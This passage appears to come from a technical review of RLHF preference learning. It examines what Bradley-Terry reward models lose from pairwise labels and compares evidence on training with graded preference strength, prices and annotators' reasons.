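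The method in the last row also used no additional annotation. Its reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response, and the developer judges the response by a score near the bottom of that distribution. A helpful but harmful response does well by one standard and badly by the other, so its distribution is wide and its score near the bottom is low. Using this low score was essential, because without it the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary combined model did.

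### What the fit retains

A single score also cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can place A above B, B above C and C above A.

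Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley-Terry training learns from such data. Scores can reproduce the win rates exactly if and only if each response $y$ has a positive number $h(y)$ such that the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ equal $h(y)/h(y')$. The odds around any cycle of responses must then multiply to 1. In this example they multiply to $2\times2\times2=8$, so no scores can reproduce the win rates exactly.

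When no exact fit exists, they show that the training loss equals

$$C+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

where $\omega$ is the actual win rate, $C$ and $Z$ are constants, and the average gives each pair a weight according to how often the dataset contains it. KL here measures the difference between two win-or-lose probabilities. The fit therefore retains the closest set of win rates that scores can express, and is most faithful to the pairs that annotators compared most often.

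If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, which is close to the true 67%. But it also predicts that B beats C and C beats A only 43% of the time each, the reverse of what most annotators prefer. The annotators' opinions are the same in both cases, and only how often the developer has them compare each pair differs.

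Nash learning keeps the pairwise win rates instead of reducing them to scores. If three responses beat one another in a circle by equal margins, its equilibrium policy without a penalty gives each response a third of the probability. This avoids turning an unresolved disagreement into a ranking, though it does not recover how strongly anyone felt.

### From scores to behaviour

The policy is trained only on the scores, which don't show how many people were behind them, how much those people cared or which standard they applied. Training multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between their scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. A weak penalty therefore magnifies any error in the gap. An error of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.2 if $\beta$ is 1, and by 7.4 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

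The same formula explains how variety disappears. In the college example, X scores 0.41 higher than Y. If the reference model writes X and Y equally often, the trained policy writes X 60% of the time with $\beta=1$, which happens to match the vote. It writes X 88% of the time with $\beta=0.2$ and 98% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. The grant information almost vanishes, even though 40% of users want it and the scores represent the vote accurately.

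*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cites several studies of this effect, which it calls "preference collapse". As optimization gets stronger, probability can concentrate on a few high-scoring responses, which amplifies majority views and makes the model's responses less varied. Some concentration is desirable. A developer wants the model to warn the warfarin patient every time, but has no reason to want every birthday invitation to open with the same line. *Hidden Consensus* warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can lose variety if their last step is to select one of several acceptable responses as the target.

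Errors in the scores can do much more harm when the policy's movement is limited. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$, and that it has no bound if the developer samples the two responses in a pair in certain correlated ways. An example built on their proof has three responses and $\kappa=4.6$. In it, 96% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all comparisons in the dataset involve C. A beats C 4.6% of the time, and B beats C 4.9% of the time because of the minority, so the reward model scores B slightly above A.

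This would do no harm if the policy could write C. But suppose the reference model almost never writes C, and writes A and B equally often. The limit then restricts the policy to A and B, and it writes B. Users get an average of 0.04 when they could have had 0.21.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to this mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those that the reference model tends to write. In a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa$ when the two distributions of responses match, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. When they don't match, in a representative case, distortion also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse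 preferences.

That result weakens the broad claim that later stages lose the most, and suggests a simple remedy. A developer can take the responses for comparison from the reference model itself, without changing the annotation form.

### Whether strength can be compared between people

Supporters of recording strength can reply that it would correct the college example. If all users reported their gains on a common scale, a reward model could learn the average of those numbers instead of a vote share, giving X 0.6 and Y 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on reported utilities learns this average even without data on who reported them.

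It is difficult to put different people's values on a common scale. Multiplying all of one person's values by ten changes none of that person's error-free choices, so those choices cannot show whether one user's 5 is larger than another's. Economists have long disputed whether such comparisons between people are meaningful. Gölz and colleagues' bounds do not settle this, because they assume that everyone's utilities lie in the same range and that $\kappa$ is the same for everyone.

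Each practical way to set a scale also favours some people over others. If annotators state prices, students who need the grant may have the least money to offer. If they offer only a fifth as much as a well-off student would for the same benefit, Y's average falls from 2 to 0.4, and X wins again. Whitfill and Slocum's adjustment for wealth does not help if the grant question is typical of what is at stake for low-income students and the essay advice is typical for the others. Both gains then equal 1, and X again wins the vote 60 to 40.

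Recording strength also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. If the essay readers report gains of 4 instead of 1, X's average rises to 2.4 and X beats Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators already have an incentive to misreport under the Borda count, but a two-way label limits each lie to one vote. They add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

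Even honest answers may refer to different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites research in which people interpreted identical questions differently. In the paper's own analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. An average of reported strengths can therefore depend heavily on whose reports the developer includes.

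Developers can also learn about intensity without asking annotators for anything new. According to the survey, two comparisons from each person can reveal the mix of preference types in a population, under mild conditions on how those preferences are structured. One comparison each is not enough, because an indifferent population would produce the same labels as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Developers would need to keep each person's labels together instead of merging them anonymously, and they would still need to decide how much each type's gains should count.

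### Separate scores for separate reasons

Reasons address the problem of a single score more directly. If annotators mark whether safety or style decided their choice, a developer can train a reward model for each and combine them openly. The harmlessness model in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment shows how much information a separate score can preserve. A developer could reject any response that the harmlessness model scores below some threshold, then choose the most helpful of the rest. A fixed weighted sum cannot do this, because enough helpfulness would always make up for harm.

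Separate scores can also resolve a cycle of preferences. If the three groups of annotators who disagreed about A, B and C were judging by accuracy, tone and brevity respectively, each standard gives a consistent ranking that a reward model can learn. The developer still has to decide which standard matters more for a given prompt, but does so knowingly instead of letting the result depend on which pairs were sampled.

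Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues for dividing annotation in this way because annotators' judgments play different roles. Annotators may apply the designers' policy to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority as representatives of the public. A majority vote may be enough for a question about company policy, where disagreement is probably error, but for a question about what a community finds offensive, the record should show how annotators split. On Coyne's account, no single rule for combining judgments would suit all three roles.

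This reply works only if the developer changes the later stages too. If the developer adds reasons to the dataset as an extra column but the reward model still fits one score to the winners, the reasons have no effect on the policy.

### Losses that no label can repair

Some of the loss would remain even if the developer knew everyone's utilities exactly. In the college example, the best single response is Y, with an average gain of 2. If each user received the response they preferred, the average would be $0.6\times1+0.4\times5=2.6$. The 0.6 difference comes from giving everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two equally large groups want opposite responses. Any single policy achieves half of the possible welfare, while a policy that can tell the groups apart achieves all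 of it.

Their method learns such a policy from one two-way comparison per person, plus information about which groups the person belongs to. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is very different from writing open-ended text, and the developer must know the relevant groups in advance. But the improvement came from how the developer used the labels, which were no more detailed than before.

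A reward model can also be too limited to represent annotators' preferences. The survey describes a proof that, when scores must be a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. The same weights apply to every comparison, so frequent or pronounced differences between responses can influence them more than a preference all annotators share. Later work extended the result to richer reward models. More detailed labels do not remove the restriction, although a larger model or better features might.

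Finally, the reference model limits how common preference training can make a response. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. If the reference model writes that response once in a million attempts, the trained policy will write it only about 2% of the time. Annotators could write the better response, but the developer would then have to train the model on that text instead of on their preferences.

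## Whether training on preference strength improves models

A graded label can change a model only if the training loss uses the grade. Several proposed losses do, but they differ in whether they treat the grade as the size of the reward gap, the weight of a pair in training, or the share of people who would agree. Researchers report gains in most tests of these losses, but many of those tests also changed something else, and the tests that come closest to isolating preference strength mostly show smaller and less consistent gains.

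### Margins, weights and soft labels

Let $g$ be the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response, so the plain Bradley-Terry loss is $-\ln\sigma(g)$. Three methods adjust this loss with a number the developer picks for each level of preference strength. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts a margin $m$ from $g$. The scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by a weight $c$, and appears in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compares training methods on a dataset from NVIDIA. The soft-label loss assigns probability $p$ to the chosen response being better and $1-p$ to the rejected one being better.

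*Beyond Binary Preferences* lists typical settings. For "significantly better", the margin and the weight are both 3 and the probability is 0.95. For "slightly better", the margin and the weight are both 1 and the probability is 0.75.

Suppose the reward model scores the drug warning 1 point above the dangerous advice, and the annotator marked the warning "significantly better". The table shows the loss for this pair and how hard training pushes to widen the gap (the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the gap). The last column shows the push if the annotator had marked "slightly better" instead.

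| Method | Formula | Loss | Push, "significantly" | Push, "slightly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\ln\sigma(g)$ | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Margin | $-\ln\sigma(g-m)$ | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| Scaled | $-c\,\ln\sigma(g)$ | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.269 |
| Soft label | $-p\ln\sigma(g)-(1-p)\ln\sigma(-g)$ | 0.363 | 0.219 | 0.019 |

The margin and scaled losses produce a gradient about three times as large as the plain loss does on the strong preference, while the soft label produces a slightly smaller one. The soft label separates strong preferences from slight ones by reducing the gradient on the slight ones almost to zero.

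Of these four losses, only the soft-label loss has its minimum at a finite gap. Its derivative is $\sigma(g)-p$, which is zero when $g=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p=0.95$ this is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94, and the loss rises if the gap grows beyond that. The derivatives of the other losses are $-\sigma(-g)$, $-\sigma(m-g)$ and $-c\,\sigma(-g)$, which are negative at every finite gap. With a margin of 3, for example, the derivative at a gap of 3 is $-0.5$, so widening the gap still lowers the loss.

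In practice, opposing labels on similar pairs keep the gap from growing forever. Suppose annotators judge many pairs that the reward model cannot tell apart, and 90% choose the same kind of response. The gap with the lowest average loss then depends on how strong a preference both the majority and the minority report.

| Method | Everyone marks "significantly better" | Everyone marks "slightly better" |
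|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Margin | 5.08 | 3.10 |
| Scaled | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Soft label | 1.82 | 0.85 |

Multiplying every loss in a group by 3 does not move the group's minimum, so the scaled loss produces the same reward gap as the plain loss. The weights do change the gap when groups compete, for example because the network is too small to fit both of them or training stops early. They also change it when annotators who disagree report different strengths. If the 90% mark "significantly better" and the dissenting 10% mark "slightly better", the gap rises to $\ln 27$, or 3.30. But if a drug warning and a lively opening line are equally popular and the reward model can fit both, the scaled loss gives them the same gap. The margin loss gives the warning a larger gap, which is what supporters of recording strength want.

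The soft label also separates the two groups, but it can measure expected agreement rather than importance. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Under that definition, an obvious spelling correction would get the same top grade as the drug warning.

### Learned thresholds, prices and prompt scales

A developer who uses any of these three losses has to choose the numbers without knowing what the annotators meant by each level. The ordinal regression in *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns them instead. Thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\dots<\zeta_K$ divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each level, and the probability that an annotator chooses level $k$ is

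$$P(k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-g)-\sigma(\zeta_k-g), \qquad \zeta_{K+1}=\infty$$

The loss is $-\ln P(k)$, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model. The symmetric version mirrors the thresholds for the opposite preference, and small gaps in either direction count as ties.

Suppose the learned thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. With a gap of 1, the label "significantly better" has a loss of 2.127, the same as under the margin loss, because the formula for the top level reduces to the margin loss with a learned margin. For a middle level, the loss is lowest at the midpoint of its interval, which is 2.25 for "better", and a larger gap increases the loss.

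The thresholds need a penalty that keeps them small. The paper proves that once a model places every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further, so without the penalty there is no finite solution.

Whitfill and Slocum use the squared error $(g-w)^2$, where $g$ is the gap between the two reward scores and $w$ is the price an annotator puts on the improvement. The push on the gap is $2(w-g)$, which is proportional to the shortfall and reverses if the gap exceeds the price. Large prices therefore have a lot of influence. In their dataset, a full answer about data structures is labeled 6.34 better than a response that contained only an error message, while one acceptable explanation of the term "nuclear family" is labeled 0.13 better than another. When the gap is zero for both pairs, the push from the first is 49 times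 as strong as the push from the second. Whitfill and Slocum also apply the squared error directly to the policy, with DPO's log-ratios in place of reward scores, and call this method cardinal DPO (CDPO).

The last method adjusts the margin loss to the prompt. Khorasani and colleagues train the policy on

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{g-\tau m}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gap implied by the policy's log-ratios, $\tau$ sets the overall size of the margins, and $q(x)$ is a scale for the prompt, which they restrict to values between 0.5 and 2. The scale leaves the margin in place but changes how sharply the loss reacts to falling short of it. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the push is 1.96 if the scale is 0.5 and 0.37 if it is 2.

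To find the scales, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure how far each policy's gaps on the remaining prompts fall above or below the margins. They then train a small network to predict a scale from the prompt, and freeze it before training the final policy. Prompts on which the auxiliary policies fell short tend to receive larger scales, so training the final policy focuses less on them. The full version of the method also divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, because long responses can otherwise produce large gaps just by having more tokens to sum.

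### What Meta and NVIDIA found

Meta reported in *Llama 2* that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs whose responses clearly differed. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew. One reason may be that more data makes it easier to infer preference strength from how often similar responses win.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares closely matched reward models trained on the same human preferences with different losses. It reports their overall scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

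| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| From a model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Training from scratch, the scaled loss gained 1.2 points over the plain loss, while the margin loss gained nothing. Starting from a model that had learned to predict ratings of single responses, the scaled loss gained 1.0 and the margin loss 0.3. The developers think the scaled loss makes the most effective use of the grades. Starting from that model also raised the plain loss's score by 1.2 points, so the grades helped about as much as a different kind of detailed label for the same task. From scratch, the scaled model scored higher than the plain one on difficult chat questions (83.5 against 80.3) and safety (93.2 against 90.5), but lower on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

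RewardBench is a poor test of the main argument for training on preference strength. Each question compares two responses to one prompt, and a reward model gets full credit for ranking them correctly, regardless of the gap between their scores. A model that gave the drug warning and the opening line identical gaps would lose no points. The gains in the table therefore show that grades helped the reward model predict which response was preferred, perhaps because slight preferences are noisier. They don't show whether the model would make better trade-offs between prompts.

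Soft labels also originated in industry. *Beyond Binary Preferences* credits them to a 2024 report by Gunter and colleagues on Apple's language models. These accounts from Meta, NVIDIA and Apple date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show whether laboratories train on preference strength in 2026.

### Gains with simulated labels

Liu and colleagues have the clearest theory of why grades might help to predict winners. They give each graded label a value between 0 and 1 and assume that its average equals the share of people who prefer the response. Under this assumption, labels with more levels can vary less around the same average. Suppose the share is 80%. A two-way label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also mark a tie, worth 0.5, the label can be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 otherwise, which reduces the variance to 0.06. Adding levels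 at 0.25 and 0.75 can reduce it to 0.01.

From this they prove that finer labels cannot increase the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem and may reduce it. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data carries over to new data. The theorem does not quantify the improvement. It also implies that, under the same assumption, every format has the same average loss once the data are unlimited. Grades that stand for agreement therefore reduce the amount of data needed, but enough two-way labels could supply the same information, which is consistent with Meta's diminishing returns.

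To test this, they trained reward models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, five times each. A much larger reward model stood in for the population. In one version, they used its predicted probabilities as labels. In the others, they sampled labels with five, three or two levels from those probabilities.

| Labels | RewardBench accuracy, 1B model | RewardBench accuracy, 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 76.7% | 82.4% |
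| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

These gains are larger than the variation between runs, but most of them came from adding a tie option. Distinguishing "slightly better" from "better" added less than a point for the smaller model and almost nothing for the larger one. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy was about 93% to 94% with every format.

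The simulation also gives graded labels an advantage, because its labels are built to satisfy the theory's assumption, whereas a real annotator might mark "slightly better" for anything from 60% to 95% agreement. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. They concluded that some ties help. But on RewardBench the best share was 75% for one model and 25% for the other, and most differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

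Whitfill and Slocum also ran an experiment with simulated labels. A reward model scored pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. CDPO received the exact difference between the two scores, and DPO received only its sign. Both methods fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one pass over the data. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, measured relative to the starting model. It was also ahead after 2,000 steps of where DPO ended after more than 14,000, which Whitfill and Slocum take to mean that cardinal data would be better even at a tenth of the quantity. (The step counts support about a seventh.)

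The pattern of the gains supports their explanation. CDPO and DPO performed about equally well on pairs with a small difference in reward, and CDPO's advantage grew with the size of the difference. But the comparison gives CDPO perfect information about the same reward that decides the result. It also removes DPO's usual source of information about strength, because the simulated annotator always labels the same pair the same way. Human labels would give CDPO worse information and might give DPO better information.

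### Comparing losses on human grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested the losses on human grades from two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The grades have seven levels, from much worse through equal to much better. The paper trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters as reward models on each dataset and evaluated them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The accuracies below are the overall scores on each benchmark, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

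| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Ordinal regression, independent thresholds | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Ordinal regression, penalty at every threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% |

Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the highest score in 7 of the 12 settings, and its average lead over the best older method was 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 1.8 on RewardBench. The other two ordinal versions did no better than the margin and scaled losses, so learning the thresholds does not seem to be enough for an improvement. Symmetry, which means treating equally strong preferences for the first and second response the same way, may contribute as much. The ranking also varied across settings, and the margin, scaled and soft-label losses each came first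 at least once.

Every method in this table uses preference strength, so the table cannot show whether using it helps. A separate test includes the plain loss, which ignores strength. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors on RewardBench with the plain loss and 282 with the symmetric ordinal loss, a reduction of 35%. Part of this large gain may come from ties rather than grades, because the ordinal loss can learn from ties and the plain loss cannot. About 22% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons are ties, according to the counts in Khorasani and colleagues.

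In the same test, the ordinal model's errors were smaller. When it ranked the wrong response first, the average gap between the two scores was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. Smaller errors would help in policy training, since the policy moves further when the reward gap is larger. But the two models' scores may not be on the same scale, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small and nothing comparable limits the plain model's. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical gap.

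The ordinal model also predicted preference strength better than the other models did. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as about 85% on held-out data.) Margin, scaled and soft-label models, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. This is the paper's only test of whether the gaps are the right size. However, it compares predictions with the levels annotators chose, so any inconsistency in how they used those levels affects the result.

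Finally, the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels. When they moved labels by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels, even when they moved every label. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can compensate for a consistent bias. The result suggests that the benefit does not depend on annotators choosing exactly the right level, and that coarser grades might have been enough for this benchmark.

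### Training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum's test with three-prompt models came closest to testing the trade-offs their impossibility theorem is about. Each annotator priced the three improvements and then chose between the two models. CDPO, using the prices, favoured a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases. DPO, using only the winners, did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, and both counts include 12 cases in which the annotator was indifferent.

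This experiment is the best evidence that stated preference strength contains information a developer could use. It set only a single number, the mixture of the two models, and trained no neural network, so details of optimization could have had little effect on the result. This simplicity also limits the experiment, because annotators who can compare three answers may choose a model by repeating the judgment they already expressed in their prices.

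In the third experiment, annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs, and the same Mistral model was fine-tuned on them with CDPO and, separately, with DPO. The first five rows below show how often each model favoured the response that people had preferred in held-out pairs. The last row shows how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
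|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs with a difference in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs with a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, but it was no better overall at favouring the preferred response. The argument for training on preference strength implies this trade-off when training cannot improve everything at once. Weighting by price favours CDPO somewhat, because it trained on prices. The weights from Claude are more independent and show a similar, slightly smaller gain.

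None of these differences is large enough to settle the question. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more often, but that is only two more wins per hundred questions, and it still lost 94 of them. The style figures are almost exactly six ninths and five ninths, which suggests they may come from very few pairs. The comparison is also flawed because CDPO differs from DPO in its loss as well as its labels. CDPO's squared error penalizes gaps that grow too large, while DPO's logistic loss always rewards a larger gap. Training with squared error on targets of +1 and −1 would show how much of the gain comes from the loss.

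Another of their checks has a similar weakness. On held-out pairs, CDPO's gaps predicted the stated prices with 56% less squared error than DPO's, which they take as evidence that prices contain a real signal. But CDPO was trained to minimize this error, and DPO's gaps are not in units of price. If DPO's gaps were perfectly proportional to the prices but five times too large, their squared error would still be large. Rescaling DPO's gaps to fit the prices before the comparison would make the check more informative.

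### Separating strength from length and prompt

Khorasani and colleagues compared more methods under one protocol than the other studies. They trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on human grades from HelpSteer3. A separate reward model then compared each policy's answers to 800 prompts with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO. They also ran AlpacaEval on the 8-billion-parameter models. In this test, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is adjusted for length.

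The table includes three methods from earlier work. ODPO uses margins three quarters the size of the fixed margins, and MMPO uses soft labels. SimPO divides by length but uses neither preference strength nor a reference model.

| Method | Uses strength | Wins against DPO, 1B | Wins against DPO, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| DPO with fixed margins | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
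| ODPO | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| MMPO | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| SimPO | No | 51.2% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Margins and length normalization | Yes | not reported | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Margins, length normalization and learned prompt scales | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

Fixed margins are the simplest test of preference strength because they change nothing else about DPO. They made almost no difference to the small model. The large model trained with them won 54.8% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%), but its average reward was not clearly higher than DPO's and its AlpacaEval score was slightly lower. The soft labels did worse than ignoring strength. This may be partly because Khorasani and colleagues selected a setting that gives even the weakest preference a probability of 90% and a target gap of 2.2.

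The full method performs much better, and most of its lead depends on the prompt scales. Among the large models, the version with learned scales beat the version without them in 57.7% of direct comparisons. Preference strength contributes somewhat to this, because the margins help determine the scales. But Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that the scales measure how uncertain annotators were. In an earlier version, they trained a network to predict the spread of annotators' grades from the prompt. Its predictions barely correlated with the actual spread (0.015), but the policy that used them still won 54% to 56% of comparisons with DPO. The scales may work mainly by focusing training on prompts where the model can improve.

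Length normalization also makes the result harder to interpret. With the larger model, SimPO, which normalizes for length but uses no grades, beat DPO more often than fixed margins did. No run keeps the length normalization and the reference model but removes the margins, so there is no way to tell how much the grades add to the full method. The full method also uses more computation than the methods it beats, because of its five auxiliary policies.

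The size of the margins seems to matter too, though the evidence is limited. With a 1-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a version of the method without length normalization beat DPO in 60% of comparisons at the standard margin size, but in only 54% when the margins were halved or increased by half. That test had 224 prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap. The main results also come from a single training seed, and the study's intervals cover only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs.

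## Whether training on reasons improves models

Some methods of training on reasons reduce each reason to a tag or a yes-or-no answer, while others train the model to write the reason out or to imitate a response revised to reflect it. Most published results are positive. But in most of the experiments with language models, another model wrote the reasons, so those experiments cannot show whether it is worth asking annotators for their reasons.

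When a model writes a reason after seeing only the two responses and the label, the reason adds no information about the annotator beyond what those inputs already contain, by the data-processing inequality. The reason can still add knowledge from the model that wrote it, such as the fact that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding. It can also spell out a pattern that a smaller model would otherwise need many labels to find.

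### Tags predicted alongside the preference

Nayak and colleagues used human reasons. Annotators compared 350 pairs of simulated robot paths and tagged why they preferred one, for example for its "safe clearance" from obstacles. The reward model is a small network with a shared layer and two outputs: a reward for each step of the path and a probability for each tag. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tag}}+0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

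where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tag}}$ measures how badly the network predicts the selected tags. The last term, called regularization, penalizes rewards that are large or change abruptly from one step to the next. The tag term does not contain the reward, so tags can influence it only through the shared layer. If that layer has to represent the distance to obstacles in order to predict "safe clearance", the reward output can use the distance too.

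The robot then trained on its ordinary task reward plus the learned reward weighted by 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal without a collision, and how often three people preferred its paths when they did not know which version had produced them.

| Terms in the loss | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
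| Preference only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preference and tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preference and regularization | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding tags to preferences improved the results in every column, but adding regularization, which uses no information from annotators, improved them more. With regularization, adding tags raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other, and barely changed what people preferred. The tags may therefore have helped mainly by stopping the reward model from overfitting a small dataset. Training on randomly shuffled tags would test this. However, adding tags to the regularized version increased the robot's distance from obstacles at both weights, which is some evidence that the tags' content mattered.

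### Reasons that set the target

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses the annotator's reason to set the target of a soft-label loss. A person watched pairs of clips from a car-racing game and said whether the car stayed safe in each. If only one clip was safe, its target probability of being preferred was 1. If both were safe, the person chose the better one, for example because the car got further, and its target was 0.75. Ties and pairs of unsafe clips had a target of 0.5.

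While the reward model still predicts 50%, this loss pushes the reward gap twice as hard for a preference based on safety (0.5) as for any other preference (0.25). In the example of the two comparisons, a "safety" tag would make the drug warning count for more than the lively opening line.

With 500 pairs, the car trained on safety reasons drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on plain preferences. It also drove more cautiously and earned a lower score than the car trained on preferences with a tie option. Kazantzidis and colleagues then varied the targets, again with 500 pairs. The car stayed on the road more as the target for safety rose, whatever the target for ordinary preferences. In a version with potholes, the person also named the hazard. When they lowered the target for grass from 1 to 0.95, the car nearly always avoided potholes but left the road more often.

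This is good evidence that a human reason can steer a policy's behavior. But the reason acts as a measure of preference strength here, because the developer uses it only to decide which preferences to weight more heavily. The reward model receives a number and still has to learn from the clips what made one of them unsafe. The developer, not the annotator, also chooses the weights of 1 for safety and 0.75 for speed.

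### Yes-or-no principles

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, describes a method that also keeps the name of the ground. It started with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three human-written paragraphs of feedback per response. A language model, DeepSeek V3, turned each paragraph into "principles" with yes-or-no answers and cited the passage that supported each one. Feedback on the dangerous drug advice might become "accuracy of information: no" and "clarity: yes". The reward model is given a prompt, one response and one principle, and learns to predict whether the response satisfies the principle.

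A developer can choose the principle this reward model applies, for example to judge accuracy and clarity separately. The model's answers also mean the same thing for every prompt, unlike Bradley-Terry scores.

The conversion loses a lot of information, some of it deliberately. More than half of the final principles are a single word. Wang and colleagues removed the 13.8% of principles that a response only partly satisfied, because people mean different things by words such as "slightly". They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the response had raised a similar one. This left about 100,000 of about 1.2 million principles, or 8%. The filter protects against careless or eccentric feedback, but it is most likely to remove the reasons that nobody else would have guessed, which add the most to a label. For example, it would remove a principle about the insult in the invitation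 if only one annotator had noticed the insult.

According to the abstract, reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models when matched for data. They scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the top score on the JudgeBench leaderboard in September 2025. Wang and colleagues also used the method to train the open model Qwen3-32B, which then matched or beat o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three general benchmarks.

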